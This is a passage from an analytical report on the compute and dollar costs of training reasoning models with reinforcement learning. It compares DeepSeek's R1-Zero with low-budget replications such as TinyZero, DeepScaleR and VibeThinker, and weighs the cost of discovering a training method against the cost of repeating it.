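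Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many GPU-hours o1's reinforcement learning took. If it took about as many as R1-Zero's, two tenfold increases would put GPT-5 at 10 million GPU-hours, or $20 million at $2 an hour, almost four times what DeepSeek spent on pretraining V3. But o1 was probably larger than R1, and the second tenfold increase is a guess.

Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model. Epoch AI estimates that the share was less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which trained for 90 steps on about 46,000 answers. Both companies had first trained their models on reasoning written by other reasoning models, so these figures are weak evidence of how much compute a developer would need without such models to learn from.

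Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute to end soon. If developers kept increasing it tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the size of the largest training runs by 2026, and could then grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch started from an early estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later reported that the whole project, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000. Starting from the lower figure would allow a few more months of rapid growth but wouldn't change the argument.

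These estimates only cover models through 2025. Epoch AI's projection implied that reinforcement learning would become as large as pretraining at the frontier in 2026. Outsiders can't confirm that it has without data such as training curves, and *How well does RL scale* notes that companies often treat these as confidential.

### The scaling study of October 2025

Developers have long had formulas for predicting the result of a large pretraining run from small ones. Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar formula for reinforcement learning. They took a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on written reasoning, and trained it further on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on another 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. A typical run used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, 64 to generate answers and 16 to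 update the model. GB200s are newer and faster than DeepSeek's H800s.

The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling, which the score would approach with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score climbs around that point.

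The ceiling and the speed can point in opposite directions. Take two invented recipes that both start at 30% and have *B* = 2. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point at 2,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway at 1,000:

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 60%, slower | 36.0% | 45.0% | 54.0% | 58.2% | 59.5% |
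| Ceiling of 50%, faster | 40.0% | 46.0% | 48.8% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

A group limited to 2,000 hours would pick the wrong recipe for a large run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which a method that looked better on a small budget fell behind on a larger one.

They chose an S-curve over the usual power law for pretraining because the power law forecast badly. A power law fitted to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The score actually levelled off near 65%, close to the S-curve's predicted ceiling of 64.5%.

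They then changed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% |
| CISPO in place of DAPO's clipping | Higher ceiling |
| Dropping questions once the model gets 90% of its answers right | Higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens in place of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More questions per step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
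| Writing new answers while the model updates | Mostly speed |
| Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, or not | Little difference |
| More answers per question but fewer questions | Little difference |

Rounding affects the ratio ρ in GRPO, which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. Developers use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model, and the two round numbers differently, so the ratio is slightly wrong even if the model hasn't changed. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers removes much of the error.

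CISPO, a method from the Chinese company MiniMax, deals with a side effect of clipping. Under DAPO, a token whose ratio has passed the limit drops out of the update altogether. CISPO keeps it and only caps its weight, so each token contributes

min(ρ, ε_max) · A · ∇ log π

where *A* is now the advantage of the answer, as in GRPO, and π the probability of the token.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the reversals hardly moved the ceiling. Going back to DAPO's clipping slowed learning somewhat (*B* fell from 2.01 to 1.77), but the final score was similar. The more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. So whether a change raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. The ceilings of three identical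 runs differed by up to 1.5 points, so the researchers treat differences within 2 points as noise.

Using a larger model was the most reliable way to raise the performance ceiling. Llama-4 Scout, which has 16 expert networks and uses 17 billion parameters per token, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### How far a small run can predict a large one

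The forecasts were accurate over the range tested. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run closely predicted its score at 100,000 hours, and one fitted to the first 16,000 hours of Scout's training predicted its score at 45,000. In the comparison runs, the researchers forecast from 8,000 hours to 16,000. These forecasts extrapolate by a factor of two or three, and nobody has shown that a run of 100 hours can predict one of 100,000.

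There is reason to doubt that it could. Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because scores rise quickly at first and only later follow the fitted curve. Most of the cheap replications ended before that point. Pan's $30 would have paid for about 15 GPU-hours, Open-RS used 96 per run, and the Dr. GRPO run took 216. The comparison is rough because the models and chips differ, but those groups were probably measuring the early rise.

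Instability may also not show up in short runs. The researchers' original recipe broke down after about 3,500 hours, when more than a tenth of the answers exceeded the length limit. The curve also describes performance only on new questions of the kind the model trained on. Runs with small batches kept improving on those questions while their scores on other tests stagnated.

This makes the knowledge expensive to obtain, because a ceiling shows only when a run gets near it, and comparing two settings properly therefore takes two long runs. Each of the 16,000-hour runs would cost $32,000 even at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an older chip, and the whole study would cost at least $800,000. Using the result costs almost nothing, because switching the last layer to 32-bit arithmetic is a small software change. Khatri and colleagues themselves built ScaleRL entirely from methods others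 had published.

A small group can adopt the better settings for free, but it still has to pay for a long run to reach the higher ceiling.

### VibeThinker-1.5B and JustRL

In November 2025 the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The company said the model outperformed R1 in mathematics and cost $7,800 to train. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* how they built it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Alibaba's small mathematical base model.

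They began with imitation. During training they saved versions of the model, picked the ones with the highest pass@k in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and averaged their parameters. They used pass@k rather than pass@1 because they wanted a model that tried many different approaches, so that reinforcement learning would have more to select from.

For the reinforcement learning they multiplied GRPO's advantages by a weight that favours questions the model gets right about half the time:

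w = exp(−λD), where D = *p* log(*p* / 0.5) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) / 0.5)

and *p* is the share of correct answers. If λ is 1, the weight is 1 at *p* = 50% and 0.63 when one answer in 16 is correct. This partly undoes GRPO's bias towards rare successes, which Liu and colleagues had found.

| | Base model | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
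| HMMT 2025 (university-run school competition) | 0.6% | 50.4% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 0.0% | 55.9% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 16.4% | 46.7% | 71.5% |

The mathematics scores are averages over 64 answers per problem, so luck in sampling can't explain them. The lead over R1 is less certain, because DeepSeek later reported 75% for R1 on AIME 2025, which would make the two models level. Matching R1 would still be remarkable for a model with less than 1/400 of the parameters, but this applies only to mathematics.

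Xu and colleagues argue that their base model can't have memorised the 2025 exams because Alibaba released it in September 2024. They are right about the base model, but they collected their own training data later, and for that data they relied on the same kind of ten-word filter as DeepSeek, which can miss paraphrases.

The $7,800 covers 3,900 H800-hours of imitation and reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compare it with $294,000 for R1 and $535,000 for MiniMax's M1, a reasoning model from mid-2025. But DeepSeek's total included the cost of generating its own reasoning examples, while Weibo took most of its data from public collections. The $7,800 also excludes any failed runs.

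By late 2025, the projects that trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had added many refinements. DeepScaleR used three training stages and Nvidia's ProRL used eight. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small models needed such elaborate methods. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, used ordinary GRPO with DAPO's higher clipping limit, trained on 17,000 problems, and kept every setting fixed throughout.

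| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student | 29.9% | 22.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 40.2% | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ProRL, second version | 51.9% | 35.7% | 53.1% |
| JustRL | 52.6% | 38.8% | 54.9% |

The same settings also raised a stronger Nvidia model's average from 56.7% to 64.3%. When the team added a penalty for long answers or a more lenient answer checker, results could get worse.

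JustRL used a simple recipe but a long training run. Over 4,380 steps, the model generated about 9 million answers, more than R1-Zero did. Each of the two models took about 15 days to train on 32 A800 chips, or roughly 11,500 GPU-hours, three times DeepScaleR's total. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $23,000 per model. JustRL reports using half as much compute as ProRL, but the ratio is rough because the comparison counts every answer at its maximum permitted length, and JustRL's answers soon averaged well under a third of that maximum.

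JustRL suggests that small projects had been spending their budgets on complex methods when they could have trained for more steps. It also avoided the expense of searching for settings, because DAPO's team had already published good ones.

### Training thirteen numbers

Other researchers reduced the number of parameters they trained. Wang and colleagues had already shown with Tina that LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model, was enough to improve R1's student. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Even the smallest LoRA adds about 2.5 million trainable numbers to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix *W* to

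W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_nP_n)Vᵀ

*U*, *Σ* and *V* come from *W* and capture the directions in which it acts most strongly. Each *P* is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*_n, which all the matrices in the model can share.

Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the school word problems of GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Imitation with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes the model absorb every word of a solution, relevant or not, while a reward carries at most one bit per answer. The model received about 90,000 right-or-wrong rewards in the GSM8K run, which amount to at most about 11 kilobytes of information about correctness.

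The gain of 15 points is probably inflated. In another table of the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and 13 numbers bring it to 91.8%. The results on harder tests are more informative:

| | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average of six tests | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of six tests | 37.2% | – | 43.7% | 59.5% |

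Training 196 numbers gave the chat model 87% of the gain from full training. The math model got 29% of the gain with 196 numbers and 70% with 392. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen for the same result. Morris and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. That fits the earlier evidence that short runs mostly bring out existing ability.

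As with LoRA, this saves memory but does little to reduce the computation needed to generate answers. It also cuts how much data chips must exchange and makes other training methods practical. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) replaces GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, which searches directly for good parameter values.

Small additions also suit rented training. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, found that even the smallest LoRA can match full training. The company sells a service called Tinker, which runs the model on the company's own chips while customers write the training loop and supply the data. Customers don't need to manage a cluster, but they still pay for the tokens their model generates.

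### What small models have caught up with

In June 2026 Weibo released VibeThinker-3B. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matches DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, on the 2026 AIME. The paper doesn't give the training cost or name the "strong teacher models" used to write the model's examples of reasoning.

DeepScaleR saved compute by starting with a low length limit and raising it later. This had worked for VibeThinker-1.5B, but the low limit damaged the 3-billion-parameter model's long reasoning, and raising it later didn't fully repair the damage. The team instead allowed 64,000 tokens from the beginning. Presumably the better a model already reasons, the more a low limit interrupts its reasoning.

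The delays between large models' AIME scores and small models' matching ones have been short:

| Large model | Small model | Delay | Small model's stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024: 44.6% on AIME 2024 | DeepScaleR, February 2025: 43.1% | 5 months | $4,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 70% or 75% on AIME 2025 | VibeThinker-1.5B, November 2025: 74.4% | 10 months | $7,800 |
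| o3, April 2025: 88.9% on AIME 2025 | VibeThinker-3B, June 2026: 91.4% | 14 months | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025: 94.2% on AIME 2026 | VibeThinker-3B, June 2026: 94.3% | 6 months | – |

These delays measure how long small models took to match a score, not how long it took to reproduce a method. All three small models were trained on a stronger model's reasoning before their reinforcement learning began, so the delay depends partly on when a suitable stronger model became available. DeepScaleR matched o1-preview five months after o1-preview's release but within weeks of R1's.

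AIME has also become too easy to separate the best models. Most of the leading ones in Xu and colleagues' comparison score between 90% and 96% on the 2026 exam, a range of less than two problems. A small model that only matches o1-preview is therefore far behind the frontier, and harder or broader tests show how far even VibeThinker-3B still has to go:

| | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Best model compared |
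|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3% | 94.2% | 95.8% (GLM-5) |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3% | 90.2% | 97.9% (GLM-5) |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 76.4% | 78.3% | 83.8% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| OJBench (competitive programming) | 38.6% | 48.4% | 58.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2% | 82.4% | 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The comparison ends with models available in June 2026. Developers have released stronger ones since, so the gaps in late 2026 are probably wider.

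Memorisation is unlikely to explain the programming results. In LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, 123 of VibeThinker-3B's 128 programs passed on the first submission, compared with 128 for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 111 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The contest problems are short and self-contained, however, and a model can score well on them without being able to work on a large program.

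Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing reasoning from knowledge. They propose that a few billion parameters can hold the skills of searching, checking and correcting, while the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts. The 22-point gap on GPQA fits this hypothesis, but the training may also explain part of the gap. It concentrated on problems with checkable answers, and a small model trained differently might do somewhat better on science.

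Low-budget training has also taught models to use tools, such as looking things up or running programs while they work. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes runs in which models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to plan trips with up to 60 tool calls. Reinforcement learning used only 1,000 invented tasks and ran on 8 or 16 A100 chips. But the small models first imitated 1,198 examples written by a much larger DeepSeek model, and a version of that model also converted their plans into a form that a program could score. Planning a trip is also far simpler than the software projects that companies now give their leading models.

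These projects still have not replicated proof writing. Their mathematics rewards depend on the final answer, and even IMO-AnswerBench, which uses olympiad problems, grades only the answer.

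## What it cost to discover the method and what it cost to repeat it

Nobody has published both the cost of discovering how to train a reasoning model and the cost of repeating the same result. DeepSeek gave the price of the run that produced R1-Zero but not of the experiments before it, and most of the cheap projects aimed at a smaller result. The available figures are still enough to reject the popular idea that a method discovered for $202,000 was repeated for $30 within days.

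### A ledger for four projects

| | R1-Zero | TinyZero | DeepScaleR | Open-RS3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | AIME 2024: 15.6% → 77.9% | Learns to search and check in Countdown | Gains about 8 points on AIME 2024 when retested | Gains about 1 point when retested, within the noise |
| Final run | $202,000 | Under $30 | $4,500 | $42 |
| GPU-hours | 101,000 (H800) | About 15, at $2 an hour | 3,800 (A100) | 96 (A40) |
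| Failed runs and smaller trials | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Up to $84 for the other two attempts, otherwise unknown |
| Models it started from | $5.6 million, paid by DeepSeek itself | $0.5–1.2 million | $6.0–6.5 million | $6.0–6.5 million |

The unreported part of R1-Zero's cost is probably large. DeepSeek gave no GPU-hours for its trials of several smaller models, tree search and step-level rewards, and it left out wages. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and credits two of them, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewards for correct final answers are enough to produce long chains of thought.

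The last row is mostly an estimate. Alibaba says it pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, TinyZero's 3-billion-parameter base model needed up to

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. At those rates, pretraining the model that the Berkeley group downloaded for free would have taken 260,000 to 610,000 GPU-hours on H800s, or $0.5 to $1.2 million at $2 an hour. The model therefore probably cost more to train than R1-Zero's entire reinforcement learning run.

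DeepScaleR and Open-RS relied on even more earlier spending. Both started from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would have cost about half as much to pretrain. That model was then trained on solutions written by an intermediate version of R1. To produce those solutions, DeepSeek needed its $5.6 million base model, the $202,000 run for R1-Zero, and at least part of the $92,000 it spent on R1 and its training data.

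Adding up these inherited costs across projects would count the same spending repeatedly, because Alibaba and DeepSeek each paid once and any number of groups can use the same download. None of the cheap projects could have started without that original spending.

### What the ratios compare

R1-Zero's final run cost about 6,700 times as much as TinyZero's and 45 times as much as DeepScaleR's. These ratios don't measure how much more it cost to discover the method than to reproduce it, because TinyZero learned a number game and DeepScaleR improved a model that could already reason. They also leave out the cost of finding the method, which DeepSeek had chosen before it started the final run.

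If the cost of inherited models is included, R1-Zero and its base model cost about $5.8 million, only 5 to 11 times the equivalent total for TinyZero. On the same basis, DeepScaleR cost slightly more than R1-Zero, because its total includes everything DeepSeek spent on R1-Zero.

The DeepScaleR ratio also depends on the assumed rental price. Luo and colleagues put the run at $4,500. Dang and Ngo put it at $3,629, based on eight GPUs for 240 hours at $1.89 an hour. That is 1,920 GPU-hours, about half the 3,800 the developers reported, and it seems to leave out the later stages, which used 32 GPUs. At DeepSeek's $2 an hour, 3,800 GPU-hours would cost $7,600. R1-Zero cost between 27 and 56 times as much as DeepScaleR, depending on the estimate.

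Converting to FLOP avoids the price problem but adds uncertainty about utilisation. Denain and Wu give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, which together span 1 to 20%. The table applies that combined range to each run, using peak speeds of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, 3.1 × 10¹⁴ for the A100 and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the A40. For TinyZero, it assumes that $30 bought 15 hours on chips as fast as an H800.

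| | Reinforcement learning run | Pretraining of the model it was built on |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 4 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²² FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| TinyZero | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²³ |
| DeepScaleR | 4 × 10¹⁹ to 9 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Open-RS3 | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²³ |

If utilisation was the same in every run, R1-Zero used about 84 times as much computing as DeepScaleR. That is nearly double the ratio in dollars, because an A100 does a third as much arithmetic per hour as an H800 but rented for more than half the price. Pretraining TinyZero's base model took at least 30,000 times as much computing as its $30 reinforcement learning run. For R1-Zero, pretraining took at least 40 times as much as reinforcement learning. So TinyZero depended far more than R1-Zero did on work others had already done.

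### The closest like-for-like pairs

A fair cost comparison requires the same starting model, the same kind of training and a similar result. The best match is DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B, because Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO later equalled its results from the same base model.

None of the three teams published GPU-hours, but the number of answers generated in training gives a rough comparison. The original run generated about 5 million, and the two repeats generated about 9.8 million and 2.6 million (not counting those that DAPO discarded), or roughly twice and half as many. Answer lengths may have differed, so the range in total text generated could be wider. There is no sign that a team that already knew the method could get the same result with a hundredth of the effort.

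GPU-hours are also available for SimpleRL-Reason, the Hong Kong group's first project, and the later Dr. GRPO run, both of which applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B using competition problems. Dang and Ngo list 24 A100 chips for 36 hours for SimpleRL-Reason, or 864 GPU-hours, and estimate its cost at $1,633. Dr. GRPO took 216 GPU-hours, a quarter as many. Their scores on AIME 2024 were similar, at 26.7% for SimpleRL-Reason and 28.0% for Dr. GRPO when retested. Part of the saving may come from dropping PPO's critic.

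Repeating a result usually gets cheaper as methods improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

DeepScaleR and Open-RS seem even more closely matched. They started from the same model and used the same algorithm, and 4,000 of the 7,000 problems used to train Open-RS2 and Open-RS3 came from DeepScaleR's collection. DeepScaleR cost 107 times as much as Open-RS, but only DeepScaleR's improvement held up when retested, so Open-RS did not show that $42 was enough to achieve the same gain.

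Most of the savings in cheap projects came from training for less time, on shorter answers and easier tasks. Luo and colleagues estimated that following R1's full training schedule would cost at least $83,000 even for a far smaller model, which is about 40% of the cost of R1-Zero's run.

### Why search costs more than repetition

A group that doesn't know which method works has to pay to test the ones that don't. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 candidate methods on a small model for $10,000 each, finds one that works, and confirms it on a large model for $200,000. It spends 20 × $10,000 + $200,000 = $400,000. Someone who is told which method works can repeat the small test for $10,000.

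That makes a ratio of 40 to 1, but it compares a large result with a small one. Anyone who wants the large result still has to pay $200,000, and then the ratio is only 2 to 1. In general, if there are *N* candidates, each trial costs *c* and the full run costs *F*, then

cost of discovery ÷ cost of repeating the full result = (*Nc* + *F*) / *F* = 1 + *Nc* / *F*

So knowing the answer saves most when the trials together cost much more than the final run.

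The example also assumes that the laboratory knows one of the 20 methods works. Suppose instead that there is only a one-in-five chance that any of them does. Then laboratories will on average pay for five full sets of trials, or $1 million, for each success:

| What the group knows | Average cost of the small result | Average cost of the large result |
|---|---|---|
| There is a one-in-five chance that the list contains a working method | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
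| One of the 20 methods works | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Which method works | $10,000 | $200,000 |

OpenAI's announcement of o1 moved other laboratories roughly from the first row to the second, and DeepSeek's report moved them to the third. (A laboratory that tests one method at a time and stops when it succeeds would need 10.5 trials on average in the second row, so it would spend about half as much on trials.)

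The figures in the table hold only if a $10,000 trial correctly shows whether a method works. If the method works only on a large model, every trial has to use one, and running all 20 costs $4 million.

The Tina project published something close to a full account of both costs. All its experiments together cost $526, about 58 times the $9 cost of its best model. The search was still cheap, because the project borrowed most of its settings.

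### How much AI companies spend on experiments

Companies rarely publish what they spend developing a single method, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents, which used projections for the last months of the year, listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled that figure. It then estimated the cost of each final run from the model's size or the number of chips used.

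This estimate can't show what it cost to discover o1's method. Most of the money for final runs probably went to GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model. Using values within Epoch AI's ranges, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $346 million out of roughly $500 million. For o1 and its relatives, Epoch AI assumed that each took 1 to 30% as much computing as its base model. If that base was GPT-4o, the range is 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too wide to be much help. Even the low end is above the highest estimate for R1-Zero, but it is based on Epoch AI's assumption, not on anything OpenAI disclosed.

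Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026:

| | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because such companies can read papers, hear rumours, study the leading models, train on those models' output, or learn that something is possible. MiniMax fits this expectation, while Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it. But about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from an uncertain estimate for one video model. Excluding the final runs of its video models would lower the company's share to about 12%, though that figure is too low because the total would still include research spending on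 those models. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

The figures do show that a follower can have a cheap final training run and an expensive research programme. MiniMax's reasoning model M1 reportedly cost $535,000 to train, less than 0.4% of what the company spent on research and development computing over about a year. Much of the other spending had nothing to do with M1, but outsiders who looked only at M1's training cost would have badly underestimated the cost of running a laboratory that could build it.

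### What it costs to imitate other inventions

The economists Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied the same problem in other industries in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), using data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the original companies estimated what it would cost to copy the other 14.

On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. But for about half the products, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the original company had practical know-how that its rivals lacked and that wasn't disclosed in any patent.

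These ratios are far higher than TinyZero would suggest, mainly because Mansfield and colleagues counted every cost of bringing an imitation to market, including research, prototypes, factories, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. A comparable figure for R1 would include a base model, a research team, failed runs, and the service that delivers the model to users. The Berkeley group needed none of this because it was not trying to build a competing product. Copying software can also be cheaper than copying a chemical plant, so there is no reason to expect 65% to hold for AI.

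A single undisclosed setting can add weeks of work to a replication. The DAPO team knew DeepSeek's published formula, but its first attempt scored far below DeepSeek's. Part of the solution was to raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. One of DeepSeek's researchers had proposed a large limit to improve GRPO, but the January report did not mention it. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had set the limit to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, explaining that a low value cuts too many tokens out of the training and a high one can make training unstable.

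Mansfield also found that patents raised the cost of copying patented products by only 11% in the median case, and that rivals copied 60% of the successful ones within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the application would have revealed what the company was keeping secret. OpenAI likewise relied on secrecy with o1, which worked for about four months, until other companies developed and published a method of their own.

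### Three explanations for the low prices

Easier targets explain nearly all of the 6,700-to-1 ratio. DeepSeek's model used 37 billion parameters for each token and TinyZero's used 3 billion, which accounts for a factor of about 12. The remaining factor of about 550 must come mostly from TinyZero's model writing fewer and shorter answers, since Countdown needs much less text than olympiad mathematics. Better information can't explain the ratio, because both groups already knew how to do the training when they started these runs.

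The small runs worked because stronger base models were free to download. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that kept the method fixed and changed the model. In SimpleRL-Zoo, the same settings raised Qwen2.5-7B's AIME score and left Llama-3.1-8B's unchanged. STaR already had much of the method in 2022, but only GPT-J to train. Pretraining GPT-J on about 400 billion tokens took roughly 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. TinyZero's model has half as many parameters, but Alibaba used more than 20 times as much computing to train it.

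New information explains the timing of these runs. Universities could have afforded the small run from September 2024, when Qwen2.5 came out, but most outsiders spent the next four months on other designs. Within days of DeepSeek's report, groups in Berkeley and Hong Kong announced successful runs of the simple recipe. The base model and the price of computing had changed little in the meantime, and these runs didn't use DeepSeek's new distilled models.

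The Hong Kong group says it had already run many of its experiments before DeepSeek published. If so, it did not get the method from DeepSeek's report, though the report may have given it a reason to publish. Its first project used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, which came out a week after OpenAI announced o1, so when the group ran those experiments it could already have known that reinforcement learning had produced a reasoning model.

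The three explanations therefore account for different things. A base model worth at least half a million dollars made a small run possible, an easy task kept the cost of that run to $30, and a published recipe led people to try it in January 2025 rather than a few months earlier.

### Could a small group have found the method before September 2024?

There is a fairly strong case that a university group could have discovered the method. Rewards for correct answers, repeated sampling and training on a model's own successes were all public by 2022. In February 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO together with a good 7-billion-parameter base model for mathematics. When Zeng's group in Hong Kong later applied the simple recipe to that model, its average score on six tests rose by 18 points. A comparable run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B cost about $1,600, so a university group could have afforded this experiment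 in the spring of 2024.

A more striking result became possible in August 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B. DeepSeek later trained this 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone and reached 22.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, more than double the 9.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. A small group that got this result would have known it was important, but it would have had only a few weeks to do so before o1 appeared. DeepSeek's run took about 10,000 update steps, and DeepSeek did not disclose what it cost.

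The results would have been much less impressive before August. Despite its higher average, DeepSeek's earlier mathematics model scored only 0.6% on AIME in the Hong Kong test. On easier tests, ordinary instruction tuning could produce large gains too. Even when the base model was later and stronger, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version beat the Dr. GRPO model on MATH-500. A group that saw such results in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that reinforcement learning was a roundabout way to get the gains that ordinary training already provided.

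DeepSeek's results with its first small models were not very encouraging, and it saw substantial gains only from 32 billion parameters upwards. Even R1-Zero began using the word "wait" frequently only after step 8,000 of 10,400. If every step had cost the same, DeepSeek would have spent about $155,000 on the run by then. The true figure is probably lower, because later answers were longer, which made later steps more expensive. A group with a few thousand dollars would have stopped long before it saw this change.

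Research on pretraining suggests this may be a common problem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with individual improvements removed and found that the improvements they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10. Adding estimates from other papers brought the total to less than 100.

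Most of the missing efficiency seemed to come from improvements that matter more as models grow. The main one was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Suppose the error of each design, above the lowest achievable level, falls with computing *C* as

*L* = *a* / *C*^α for the LSTM and *L* = *b* / *C*^β for the transformer

To reach a given error *L*, the LSTM needs (*a*/*L*)^(1/α) and the transformer needs (*b*/*L*)^(1/β). The transformer's advantage is the first divided by the second, which is proportional to

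(1/*L*)^(1/α − 1/β)

If β is larger than α, this grows as the error falls. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. That is a very long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and small errors in the exponents would change the result considerably.

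Another improvement would have been harder to spot in small runs. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data, and in 2022 DeepMind published a better one, known as Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform about equally well at the sizes tested in 2020 and that Chinchilla does better only in larger runs, so a laboratory limited to small runs would have had no reason to prefer it. They conclude that a shortage of computing can prevent researchers from discovering an improvement as well as from using it, and that some methods might look harmful in a small test.

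They did not study reinforcement learning for reasoning, so applying their conclusion to it is an analogy. But the available results look similar. Open-Reasoner-Zero's smallest model scored only 1.0% on AIME 2024 after the same training that brought its largest to 48.1%. (The larger base model was also better to begin with, so these scores overstate how much the effect of training grew.)

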